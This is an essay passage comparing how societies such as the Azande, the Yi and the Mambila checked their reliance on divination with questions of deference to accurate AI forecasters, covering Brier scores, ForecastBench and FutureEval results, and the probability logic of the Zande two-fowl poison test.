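# How societies have checked deference to oracles, and what that suggests for predictive AI

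## Oracles, deference and AI forecasters

Divination is a recognised procedure for learning about hidden things or the future from signs, spirits or gods. Among the Yi of Sichuan, in southwest China, a diviner drops an egg yolk into a bowl of water, stirs it and reads the bubbles to learn which animal a sick client should sacrifice. Roman officials watched birds, and readers of the Chinese *Yijing* sort yarrow stalks. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, think it likely that most human societies, and possibly all, have had some form of divination. People have used it to decide whether to go to war and where to look for lost cattle.

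An oracle is a source, human or not, whose answers people treat as authoritative on matters they cannot settle alone. The priestess at Delphi in Greece was an oracle, and so is a credit-scoring program if the loan officer treats its number as final. An interpreter turns an oracle's output into advice, as a diviner does when reading an egg yolk or an analyst does when explaining to a minister what a 30% forecast means for the budget. Deference is adopting a source's answer, wholly or in part, in place of one's own judgment. A villager defers wholly if he meant to sacrifice a pig but sacrifices a chicken because the diviner said to. Deference is partial when an investor who thought a rate cut 50% likely reads a forecast of 90% and settles on 70%.

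Many societies that consulted oracles to make decisions also limited how much they relied on them. They asked the same question twice, kept diviners apart, restricted what interpreters could do, appealed from one oracle to another and recorded what happened. Divination was mostly no better than chance, so there was little accuracy for these checks to protect. AI systems now give probabilities for elections, wars and interest rates about as accurately as the best human forecasters, so it is worth asking which of the old checks would keep reliance on an accurate source in proportion to its accuracy and keep its answers open to dispute.

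### Measuring a forecaster

An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities or estimates for events not yet known. Nobody can judge one from a single answer, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

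The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 90% chance of surviving a confidence vote, a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting through March, and a central bank a 20% chance of raising rates. The government survives, the ceasefire collapses and the bank leaves rates alone. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. They add up to 0.54, nearly all of it from the ceasefire, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who answered "50%" three times would score 0.25.

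Calibrated reliance means trusting a source as much as its accuracy on that kind of question warrants. For example, a farmer might plan tomorrow's harvest around the weather forecast but give little weight to the same service's outlook for a day next month. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a prediction and have it changed or set aside. A loan applicant has it if she can find the false entry behind her credit score, correct it and get a new decision. Accuracy doesn't guarantee contestability, since a score that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is still wrong about the other five, who may have no way to challenge it.

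### What divination was for

Scholars disagree about whether people who consulted diviners wanted accurate information at all. Hong (2025) surveys the alternatives in *Divination*. Victor Turner, who studied the Ndembu of central Africa, described diviners who drew out the tensions within a group of clients and worked towards a verdict that most of them would accept. George Park argued that a diviner who chooses a house site makes the decision to live near one's kin or move away from them less personal. Other writers emphasise political legitimacy. For example, Octavian, Julius Caesar's heir, told Romans that the comet of 44 BCE was Caesar's soul rising to heaven, which helped him politically. Bronisław Malinowski and many after him thought that magic and divination steady people who face dangers they cannot control. Omar Khayyam Moore proposed in 1957 that Naskapi hunters in Labrador, who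 read the cracks in a heated caribou shoulder blade to choose a direction, were in effect picking at random. He thought this helped them because hunters who keep returning to the last good spot empty it of game.

The anthropologist Martin Holbraad has made the bluntest case against the plain reading. He wrote that if divination is a technique for learning about the world, "it is an astonishingly bad one", and concluded that it must be wrong to treat diviners as people trying to supply accurate information. This does not follow, because people can use a method for a purpose it serves badly. For centuries, patients sought bloodletting because they wanted to get well, although it was a bad treatment.

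Hong and Henrich defend the plain reading mostly by pointing to what people did. Greek generals repeated their sacrifices before battle. If the aim had been to raise morale, they would have stopped at the first favourable sign, but they often did not. Chinese armies repeated divination in the field to settle on a date for action. Nupe diviners in northern Nigeria threw their shells two or three times to see whether the pattern came up again, and the Tiv of the 1950s wanted at least four signs from a divining chain to agree. The Santal of South Asia repeated a twig-planting procedure to locate a witch, and when the verdicts conflicted, they suspected her of hiding her location.

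In Taiwanese temples, a confirmed answer typically takes three favourable throws of the divining blocks in a row, according to Hong, who compares the throws to coin flips. If each throw is like a coin flip, chance alone will produce a "yes" one time in eight. Requiring three throws makes chance confirmations rarer, but it can't make the blocks a source of information.

The most direct evidence comes from four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples of southwest China who also have access to hospitals. Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 villagers, and 96% said that some diviners were better than others. Villagers saw nothing wrong with consulting several diviners. The study reports 16 villagers' answers on this point, and all 16 compared it to consulting several doctors. The Yi also use a second kind of divination to check the first. An egg-yolk diviner chooses an animal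 to sacrifice, and a client who doubts the choice goes to another diviner, who asks whether that sacrifice will appease the spirit, burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks, a result the Yi call "evidence".

This procedure has strengths as a cross-check (a second question, procedure or source used to test a first answer), since both the person and the method change. Its stopping rule is weak, because the client repeats the whole process until the cracks in the bone are favourable. If the cracks were favourable half the time regardless of the truth, half of all proposals would pass at the first attempt, and a client who kept trying would eventually find a sacrifice that passed.

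Hong and Henrich also asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination or magic works. The average answer was 64%, the most common answer was about three quarters, and 83% of respondents gave a figure above half. Nine per cent, about four people, said it never works. Age, sex and schooling made no visible difference. The answers may lean towards scepticism, because the question grouped divination with magic under a Chinese word that usually translates as "superstition", and the interviewer was an ethnic Han visitor from the United States. Hong and Henrich warn against taking the percentages literally. Still, most of these people held a middling opinion of a procedure they used. Checking makes sense for people with that opinion, because they trust the procedure enough to consult it but not enough to accept every answer.

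Clients could judge a diviner's accuracy by their own suspicions. Hong retells a case that Suzette Heald recorded among the Gisu of Uganda, in which a sick schoolboy rejected every cause and every name that a diviner suggested. The boy admitted afterwards that he had suspected witchcraft all along and that one of the names was possible, but he had wanted the diviner to reach the answer unaided. His test was quite strict, but a diviner could pass it by telling people what they already believed.

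Hong and Henrich argue, against the rival theories, that most of divination's other functions depend on people believing it works. A general can stage a good omen to hearten his troops only if the troops think omens are informative. Farmers in late imperial China used geomancy, the reading of "earth veins" in the land, as a legal ground for resisting railways, and this worked because so many people thought geomancy was valid. The argument is strong for legitimacy, fairly strong for anxiety and weaker for settling disputes, since people who know a coin toss is random will still use one to end a quarrel. But clients of diviners looked for more skilful ones and paid extra for a good reputation, which people don't do with coin-tossers.

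We can understand the checks without settling much of this dispute. Consulting a second diviner or repeating a throw makes sense only if somebody involved thought the answer might be wrong and cared whether it was. That can be true even if accuracy was not the only motive, or not everyone's, and even if the procedure did not work. A king could want a reading to impress his court, calm his nerves and be correct. Some rulers probably wanted only cover for their decisions, and Hong mentions Mesopotamian kings whose diviners read omens favourably out of expediency. We would expect few serious checks in such cases. Hong and Henrich address the separate question of why people kept believing in procedures that did not work, using a model in which, among other things, failures are underreported.

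### How accurate AI forecasters are

The human benchmark for AI forecasters is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts on public questions. Tetlock's earlier work found that subject specialists predicted political and economic events barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

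Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with people. Every question is about an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the answer in its training data. ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices or conflict records, and takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or publish probabilities. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

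Nine months later the gap had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, is a pipeline built around language models. It breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute gives those questions extra weight because many concern one-off events, where looking up past frequencies helps a forecaster less.

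"Indistinguishable" here means that the results fail to show a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that there is none. For Cassi, the institute reports a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

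Harford gives later figures on ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who answers "50%" to everything scores 50. His description fits the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the figures can be converted back to Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Index, autumn 2026 | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
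| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| General language models, no special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones. *The copier line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark, shows that the superforecasters' index fell 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts, because the scale's anchor had moved. Comparing scores from the same date is fairer, but Harford remarks that even then everyone on the list is closer to guesswork than to omniscience.

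The institute acknowledges that its main weakness is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Humans and machines therefore answered different questions, and comparing them relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that grows less reliable with time. Many of the confidence intervals also overlap, and the institute interprets its results as evidence of parity more than of an AI lead.

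Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* goes much further. The company has a commercial stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are worth considering. The people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise. Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like what decision-makers need to know. The company also suspects that some systems mostly repeat the market prices they can see, and *The copier line* found no forecaster on the benchmark that demonstrably beat those prices. The objection about teamwork seems the most serious, because it means that "parity" compares the best machines with superforecasters working below their best.

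Good Judgment also cited the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but that was already out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the whole series. It compares a team of bots with a team of professionals on the same questions at the same time, so it avoids the frozen baseline. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals won. The bots scored −17.7 points a question in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.03 in the second, then −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer result was close to a tie, and the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, though professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

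Open tournaments suggest the same, though luck affects their results more. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in late August. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he too has an interest in the results. He says the tournament results are more like those of exhibition matches than of strict head-to-head tests.

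The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 that would replace the 2024 baseline, but no results had appeared by early December. Until they do, the fair reading is that AI forecasters roughly equal the best humans on short-range public questions. The Metaculus contest is stronger evidence for this than ForecastBench.

### What changes when the oracle is accurate

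Writers were comparing prediction software with oracles before it was as good as it is now. The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes the comparison at length in *Prophecy* (2026), excerpted in Literary Hub, and calls technology executives "our new prophets". She treats oracles primarily as businesses. Delphi depended on income from its visitors, and freelance seers tended to recommend remedies that only a seer could supply, much as technology companies now sell AI to moderate the bad content that their own algorithms help to spread.

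Her best case is Alexander of Abonoteichus, who ran a snake oracle on the Black Sea in the second century. Clients handed in questions under a wax seal and got them back answered, with the seal apparently unbroken. According to the satirist Lucian, Alexander lifted the wax with a hot needle. He also kept records of his important prophecies, and when one failed he destroyed the entry and wrote a better one. Seals and written records are sensible checks on an oracle, but Alexander controlled both.

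Véliz also worries that prediction turns into control. Harford quotes her as saying that the only way to be certain where a person will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Accurate predictions don't remove this worry, because the prediction may have helped cause the outcome. For example, if a lender charges more for a loan because its program predicts default, the higher charge can help cause the default, which then counts as a correct prediction.

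*Algorithmic Divination* (Lazaro, 2023) focuses more on how people justify divination and algorithmic prediction. Lazaro cites Cicero's dialogue on divination, in which Cicero's brother Quintus defends the diviners by looking at "the results rather than the causes". Quintus argues that nobody needs to explain why a crow on the left means one thing and a raven on the right another, because people have watched such signs for ages and recorded what followed. Lazaro finds the same argument among big data enthusiasts who say that prediction matters more than explanation. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited because divination has varied so much, and he discusses only the Greek and Roman kind.

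The likeness is real, but Quintus may have gone wrong in his evidence rather than his principle. He also pointed to medicinal plants, which people used successfully long before anyone could explain how they worked. Judging a method by its results is reasonable if someone counts all of them, but Quintus offered a collection of successes. ForecastBench and FutureEval fix the questions in advance and score misses as well as hits, which no college of augurs is known to have done.

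That scoring changes how useful a check is. A Yi villager who ignored the cracks in the bone lost no accuracy, because the cracks didn't predict anything. But deferring could do harm. Doctors near Hong and Henrich's field sites said that people who went to traditional healers first often reached hospital late, for instance after appendicitis had become acute. Almost any check that made people slower to defer to a diviner was therefore useful.

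Deferring to an accurate forecaster and disputing it both have drawbacks. On the ForecastBench averages, an ordinary person who replaced the best AI's probability with her own on every question would raise her average squared error from about 0.097 to about 0.138. An institution that needlessly disputed every forecast in three committees would lose a similar amount of accuracy, and its decisions would be delayed. She may still be right to overrule the AI on a question where she knows something it could not have found, but it is hard to pick those questions beforehand rather than overrule the AI whenever its forecast is unwelcome.

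Deference causes some losses that a Brier score doesn't measure. Harford points out that people who work through a forecast together learn from doing so, and that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarisation among participants. De Neufville thinks that using forecasts may now be harder than making them, since decision-makers need to know not only how likely something is but why, and what would change that likelihood.

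How much deference an AI forecaster deserves also depends on the kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that these systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Policy-makers more often want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a market crash if a particular party wins. The Forecasting Research Institute tested those about a year earlier, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Causal questions are harder still. A bad economy might bring the party to power, so a forecast that links the party's victory to a bad economy need not mean that the victory would harm the economy.

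Alexander finds that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. That alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Repeated errors in the same direction are much stronger evidence, but someone who kept no record of past forecasts would have no way to notice them.

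## The Zande poison oracle: asking twice and appealing upward

The Azande of central Africa kept no record of how often their oracles were right, but they built a demanding check into the most important one. On a serious question they wanted results from two fowls, and one had to die and the other survive. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of southern Sudan on and off between 1926 and 1930, according to Wheater's *Author Contribution*. His account, *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 1937), gives enough detail to work out what the check could and could not achieve.

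The Azande blamed witchcraft for nearly every death and for many smaller misfortunes. They believed a witch had a substance in his belly that could harm a neighbour while the witch slept at home. Men inherited it from their fathers and women from their mothers. Nobody could see this harm being done, so the only evidence came from oracles. The Azande also consulted oracles about adultery, marriages, long journeys and where to build a house. Princes used them to predict what the British district commissioner would do.

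### A consultation

*Benge*, the poison oracle, used a red powder made from a forest creeper. A chemist who examined Evans-Pritchard's sample thought the poison was related to strychnine. The powder was expensive, and Azande in Sudan often had to buy it from Azande in the Congo. Men met to consult the oracle at about eight or nine in the morning at the edge of the gardens, far enough from the houses to keep the matter secret and to avoid witches and people who had broken taboos. Anyone who handled the poison had to abstain beforehand from sex for about five days, and from elephant meat, fish and two slimy vegetables for three or four. The operator was therefore usually a boy of 12 to 16, or somebody in mourning, who was already observing the same taboos. Men kept women away from the oracle almost entirely.

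A 1927 photograph, catalogued in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, shows an operator named Bandutua sitting on the ground and pouring the liquid poison into a fowl's beak. He would already have dug a small hole, lined it with a leaf and mixed the powdered poison with water to make a paste. Operators held the fowl between their toes and squeezed the liquid through a leaf filter. They gave a small bird two doses and a larger one three or occasionally four.

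Meanwhile the questioner, sitting a few feet away, talked to the poison inside the fowl. He set out the case as he would have in a prince's court, with names, places and background, and the other men interrupted if he left out something important. He kept telling the poison to kill the fowl if the suspicion was true and to spare it if the suspicion was false. After the last dose the operator picked the bird up and shook it, and within about two minutes everyone could usually tell whether it would live. Some fowls went into spasms and died, while others walked off and scratched about in the grass.

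Evans-Pritchard rejected the idea that the operator cheated by varying the dose, which Europeans who heard about the oracle tended to assume. The operator worked in front of the people with most interest in the result, and seemed to know no more than they did about the outcome. Evans-Pritchard saw fowls die when the operator wanted them to live. Cheating would also have been self-defeating, because a man who faked the answer about who was bewitching him would leave the real witch free to kill him. The doses recorded at one session also count against cheating, since the three fowls that died had received one dose each and the five survivors had received two each.

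The Azande themselves worried about a simpler fraud. After a consultation the men cut a wing off the dead fowl as evidence, so an elder consulting the oracle for a court case could have cut one off any chicken without asking the oracle anything. He therefore normally took two or three witnesses.

### The reversed second test

If a husband suspected a man of adultery, for example, the questioner told the poison to kill a fowl if the man was guilty and spare it if he was innocent. He then checked the verdict by giving poison to a second fowl. If the first fowl had died, he told the poison to spare the second if the man was truly guilty. If the first had lived, he told the poison to kill the second if the man was truly innocent. A verdict was valid only if one fowl died and the other lived. If both died or both lived, the result was void and the husband had to ask again another day.

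Suppose the poison's effect has nothing to do with the question, and each fowl dies with probability p, independently of the other. A guilty verdict needs a death and then a survival, and an innocent verdict needs a survival and then a death. Both sequences have probability p × (1 − p), so the two verdicts are equally likely whatever p is.

| Result | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (first dies, second lives) | 25% | 16% |
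| Innocent (first lives, second dies) | 25% | 16% |
| Void, both die | 25% | 64% |
| Void, both live | 25% | 4% |

With strong poison that killed 80% of fowls, a single test would have condemned 80 out of 100 accused men. The two-test rule would have condemned 16, cleared 16 and left 68 undecided. If the undecided men had repeated the tests, their verdicts would have split evenly too. Someone with a biased coin can get fair results the same way, by tossing it twice, ignoring two heads or two tails, and otherwise going by the first toss. The two-test rule uses more fowls. A valid verdict takes four on average when the poison kills half the fowls and just over six when it kills 80%.

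So the rule corrected for strong or weak poison, a real problem because batches varied a lot. But like the repeated throws of the Taiwanese divining blocks, it did not make verdicts more accurate. An adulterer and a man who had never met the wife each had an even chance of a guilty verdict. By contrast, an oracle that was right nine times in ten, with independent errors, would give contradictory verdicts in only 18% of double tests.

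Evans-Pritchard says that the poison oracle contradicted itself about half the time. We would expect that rate if each fowl died by chance, with a probability close to 0.5. If the probability is the same in both tests, chance can't produce a contradiction rate below half. He gives no count behind the "half", but he lists every result from two sessions, in which 8 of the 16 fowls died. Sixteen fowls are too few to prove much. Still, the Azande could have discovered that their oracle behaved like a coin toss just by counting the void results, without finding out who had committed adultery.

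The calculation also assumes that the poison was equally deadly in both tests, but it may not always have been. Evans-Pritchard noticed that the Azande sometimes gave fewer doses in the second test to save poison. They saw nothing wrong with this because they thought poison that was working properly could show it after one dose as well as after three. Suppose the smaller amount cut the chance of death from 0.5 to 0.4. Guilty verdicts would then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and innocent ones 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so 60% of valid verdicts would go against the accused. We don't know whether using less poison made this much difference, but it could have made the procedure unfair without anyone cheating.

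People often took shortcuts. They might accept a single test if the fowl died quickly. For minor questions they mainly checked that the poison was not killing or sparing every fowl. If four fowls survived and a fifth died on an unrelated question, they could accept all five answers. A man could start paying bridewealth (the marriage payment to the bride's family) after one favourable test and leave the second for months, although the woman would not move in permanently until he had done both. Evans-Pritchard observed that people liked to get a favourable first result and then put off the test that might contradict it. But they insisted on both tests for questions about relations between two people, especially legal ones.

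A void result could also do harm by leading people to suspect others of witchcraft or sorcery. In one recorded session, the men asked whether a man named Bamina would die if he moved to his new house, and the fowl died, meaning yes. They got the same answer about his old house. They then asked about a settlement called Ndoruma's. The fowl lived, meaning he would be safe there, but the confirming fowl also lived, which contradicted the first result. One man suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had foreseen some grave misfortune other than death and was warning Bamina. The group took the results as a bad omen and asked whether either of two named men was threatening him with witchcraft or sorcery. The fowl died, meaning yes, and then the poison ran out. The group went home suspecting the two men, although under the rules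 they had learned nothing about Ndoruma's settlement.

### Cheap oracles and final ones

The Azande ranked their oracles and took a verdict only to a higher-ranked oracle for confirmation. The rubbing-board ranked as the least reliable of the three main oracles. It was a miniature wooden table with a lid, which its owner wetted and pushed back and forth while asking questions. The answer was yes if the lid stuck and no if it slid smoothly. The owner could carry the board in a bag and ask about half a dozen names in ten minutes.

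The termite oracle came next. A man pushed branches from two kinds of tree into a termite mound in the evening and returned in the morning to see which the termites had eaten. This cost almost nothing but took all night. If the termites had eaten some of both branches, people could take the more eaten one as a leaning towards yes or no. *Benge* ranked above both oracles, and nobody would have used termites to confirm its verdict.

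The rubbing-board was supposed to have a second test too, but people rarely bothered. Evans-Pritchard comments that they must have known the second test always confirmed the first. Yet the Azande trusted the poison oracle far more, even though it contradicted itself half the time. They were right to be unimpressed by the rubbing-board's consistency, because the operator's hand moved the lid, perhaps without his fully realising it, and if he already had an answer in mind, a second test would just repeat it.

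Using a cheap oracle to narrow down a list of suspects before paying for an expensive one is sensible, but it doesn't protect them if both oracles work by chance. Suppose a sick man suspects six neighbours and puts each name to the poison until he gets a valid verdict. Each neighbour has an even chance of being cleared, so all six will be cleared only one time in 64 ((1/2)⁶), and he will find at least one witch more than 98% of the time. Evans-Pritchard heard of rare cases in which the oracle cleared every adult suspect and the questioners then tried a child's name.

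The most authoritative oracles belonged to the princes and, above them, the king. Before European rule, a dead person's family who had identified the witch responsible could not claim compensation or take revenge until the prince had put the name to his own oracle. A man accused of adultery could ask for a test. He chose a respected man from the court, who consulted his own oracle on the prince's behalf, and the result settled the case. Some cases went from a provincial governor's oracle to King Gbudwe's, which could overturn the verdict. A man who thought an elder had faked a test could appeal to the king, and if the king's oracle cleared the man, the elder could never conduct official consultations again.

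Zeitlyn points out in *Spiders In and Out of Court* that the king's *benge* was no different in kind from anyone else's. The king's and princes' men took more care in using it. A prince had two or three official operators, who had to observe taboos strictly, and the man who consulted it for him had to be honest and discreet. But if the poison worked by chance, this care didn't make the verdicts more accurate. An appeal would be as likely to overturn a true verdict as a false one, and as likely to ruin an honest elder as a crooked one. The possibility of an appeal may still have discouraged fraud.

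The appeal did end the argument. Evans-Pritchard thought that if people had been able to answer the king's oracle with their own, everyone would have produced verdicts to suit themselves, with no way to choose between them. The second test also spared innocent people, though no Zande would have recognised this benefit. If nobody can kill by witchcraft, everyone accused of it was innocent, so a second oracle that cleared half of them at random spared many people. This reasoning does not apply to adultery, because some of the accused were guilty.

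Not everyone could use these protections, or needed them. In the past nobody consulted the oracles about nobles, and ordinary people rarely dared to ask them about a powerful commoner. A woman who had a question usually had to rely on her husband or brother to ask it for her.

One check didn't involve an oracle. Since witchcraft was supposed to be a substance in the belly, a family could have a dead relative's body opened to clear the family's name. If a family killed a suspected witch without waiting for the king's oracle, and the dead man's relatives could show that his belly contained no such substance, they could claim compensation at the king's court. Evans-Pritchard suspected that what people identified as witchcraft was part of the small intestine at certain stages of digestion, so an autopsy was no guide to guilt, but it could contradict the poison oracle's verdict. Nobody could get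 permission for an autopsy when a prince had ordered the execution, so this check was unavailable for the verdicts with the most serious consequences.

### Explaining the failures

Contradictory results didn't surprise the Azande, who had plenty of explanations for them. Anthropologists call these secondary elaborations, because they explain a failed prediction while leaving belief in the oracle intact. The gatherers might have picked the wrong creeper, someone might have broken a taboo, or a witch or sorcerer might have interfered. The ghosts or the owners of the forest might be angry, or the poison might be old or worn out from use. The question could also be too narrow. If a man asked whether he would fall ill this month and the fowl behaved oddly, he might conclude that he would be well this month but ill the next.

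The explanation depended on what had gone wrong. If newly gathered poison killed every fowl, people blamed the creeper, wrapped the poison up and left it for some months to "cool". If a packet that had worked before killed every fowl, they blamed witchcraft. If the poison killed nothing, they suspected a broken taboo, and after four medium-sized fowls in a row had survived, they stopped the session and later threw the poison away. When a single pair of results was contradictory in an otherwise mixed session, they took this to mean that a witch was blocking that question. These checks were quite good at detecting poison that had the same effect whatever the question, but they could not reveal that a normal-looking mixture of deaths and survivals was also unrelated to the questions.

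The Azande even had a known-answer test, in which they asked the oracle a question whose answer they already knew or would soon see. If they suspected that some poison was corrupt, they gave it to a fowl at full moon and told it to kill the bird if the speaker was going to fly up and pierce the moon with his spears that day. If the fowl died, they concluded that the poison was bad. The idea was excellent, but the test was weak because poison that killed half of all fowls at random would pass half the time, and poison too weak to kill anything would always pass, since the right answer was to spare the fowl. The Azande also used the test only to judge a particular packet, and as far as Evans-Pritchard could tell, it never occurred to them to test *benge* in general this way.

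People mostly asked the oracle questions whose answers later events were unlikely to disprove. A man told that he would die in his new house didn't move there, so he never found out whether the oracle was right. If the oracle said that a healthy young bride would not die in the next few years, it was probably right, because few healthy young women die that soon. People didn't ask whether they would kill an antelope the next day, which they could soon have checked. When a prediction plainly failed, they could say that a witch had interfered after the consultation. Evans-Pritchard thought they asked these questions because people had always asked them, not to avoid testing the oracle.

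Many Azande told Evans-Pritchard that most witch-doctors, who divined by dancing and also treated the sick, were liars who wanted money. But they thought a few were genuine, and since they couldn't tell which by watching them, they checked a witch-doctor's claims with the poison oracle. Their doubts about one kind of divination made them rely more on another. *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (Horton, 1967) describes something similar. A sick man whose treatment fails decides that his diviner was a fraud or a fool and goes to a new one, who explains how the first went wrong, perhaps by saying that the guilty spirit had hidden behind another spirit.

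Evans-Pritchard thought that this sort of doubt protected the system. Someone who says a verdict was wrong because this diviner lied or that operator slept with his wife assumes that an honest man who kept the taboos would have got it right. Failures could even strengthen belief, because blaming a witch for a bad verdict gave people one more reason to believe in witches. No single explanation was absurd, and some batches of poison really were too strong. The explanations were harmful because nobody asked how many failures they were being used to explain.

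### The contradiction that princes could see

Keeping verdicts private hid a larger problem, which was that different families' oracles contradicted each other. By the 1920s, a family whose relative had died took revenge by sending magic after the unknown witch. They waited for someone in the neighbourhood to die, then asked the poison oracle whether this was their victim. If it was, and the prince's oracle agreed, they ended their mourning. But the dead man's own family believed that a witch had killed him, and set about avenging him in the same way. One family's oracle therefore declared him a witch, while the other's declared him a witch's innocent victim.

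Neither family told the other, so neither had to face the contradiction. The princes could see it, because both families needed confirmation from the prince's oracle. Zeitlyn says royals were the only group who knew both diagnoses, and that nothing came of this because they didn't discuss it. Evans-Pritchard reports that a few other Azande had at least guessed, and that some told him privately they doubted the princes' honesty. When he put the problem to a prince named Gangura, the prince smiled and admitted that the present system was not perfect. Other princes said they would not let a family avenge a man who had himself died by vengeance magic. Evans-Pritchard thought they were lying. Nobody could check, because a family refused in this way would have kept it secret and pretended to take revenge, so that the neighbours wouldn't learn their relative was a witch.

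European rule had made this worse. Previously, a convicted witch paid compensation at once or, rarely, was executed with the prince's permission, which settled the matter. After the British ended these practices, only the secret magic remained.

### Was it irrational?

Evans-Pritchard himself answered that the Azande "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but could not reason against those beliefs, because they had no other idiom to think in. The philosopher Peter Winch objected in 1964. *Understanding a Primitive Society* (Mounce, 1973) explains that both men rejected Lucien Lévy-Bruhl's older view that some peoples' minds are unsuited to logical thought. But Winch denied that Zande beliefs about witchcraft were an attempt at something like a scientific theory. In a passage quoted in *Synopsis of Winch*, he argues that the European who presses Zande thought to a contradiction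 is the one who has misunderstood.

Winch has a point about vengeance. The Azande understood Evans-Pritchard's objection, and it didn't bother them because their concern was to do their duty to a dead relative. Winch is less convincing about the oracle itself. The Azande seem to have cared a good deal whether its answers were true. They threw away bad poison, asked it about spearing the moon, and trusted one prince's *benge* over another's partly because of how things had turned out.

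Horton, an anthropologist who worked in Nigeria, treated traditional beliefs as attempts to explain and predict. He admitted that scientists also make excuses, blaming a failed experiment on dirty apparatus much as an oracle's operator might. But in his view, scientists keep count of a theory's successes and failures and turn against it when the failures pile up, whereas nobody in the societies he described tried to keep such a count. He thought this was because they knew of no alternatives to their established beliefs, so losing one looked like chaos.

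The Zande evidence supports Horton's claim that the Azande kept no count more than it supports his explanation of why. By the late 1920s, they knew of another way to settle cases, because government courts refused to accept the oracle's verdicts. They thought these courts were worse. Husbands complained that they could hardly ever prove adultery without the oracle, and accused men complained that a court could convict them on a woman's word without letting them appeal to the oracle. Horton could reply that the courts did not offer a rival theory of why people fall ill and die. Even so, encountering another system did not by itself make the Azande start counting.

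*Witchcraft and Selfcraft* cites a more political criticism from the anthropologist Max Gluckman, who complained that Evans-Pritchard never properly connected Zande thought with the way Zande society was organised. Evans-Pritchard did make part of that connection. He doubted that the poison oracle could have kept its prestige in a democratic community, and wrote that in legal disputes its authority "was formerly the authority of the king". The princes were best placed to notice that the verdicts were inconsistent, but they also had the most to lose by saying so.

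## Spider divination and Ifá: test questions and limits on interpreters

The Azande put an easy question to the poison oracle only when they suspected a particular packet of poison. About once a month, Mambila diviners in Cameroon tested their oracle with easy questions, and they routinely repeated ordinary questions. The Mambila are farmers who live on both sides of the Cameroon-Nigeria border. The anthropologist David Zeitlyn has worked in the Mambila village of Somié almost every year since 1985 and has become an initiated diviner.

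### The pot and the cards

The Mambila's most trusted form of divination is *ŋgam dù*, known in English as spider divination, although the animal is usually a land crab. As Zeitlyn describes it, the diviner covered an inhabited burrow with an old pot that had a removable lid and no base. Inside the pot, he usually put a stick on the left and a stone on the right, and he laid two leaf cards over the hole. About ten centimetres away, he stacked the rest of the set, up to 76 cards marked with signs for things such as a palm tree.

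He then tapped the pot and asked a question with two possible answers. For example, he might tell the animal to take the stick if witchcraft had caused an illness and the stone if it had not. He put the lid back and returned ten or fifteen minutes later, by which time the animal might have come out and disturbed the cards.

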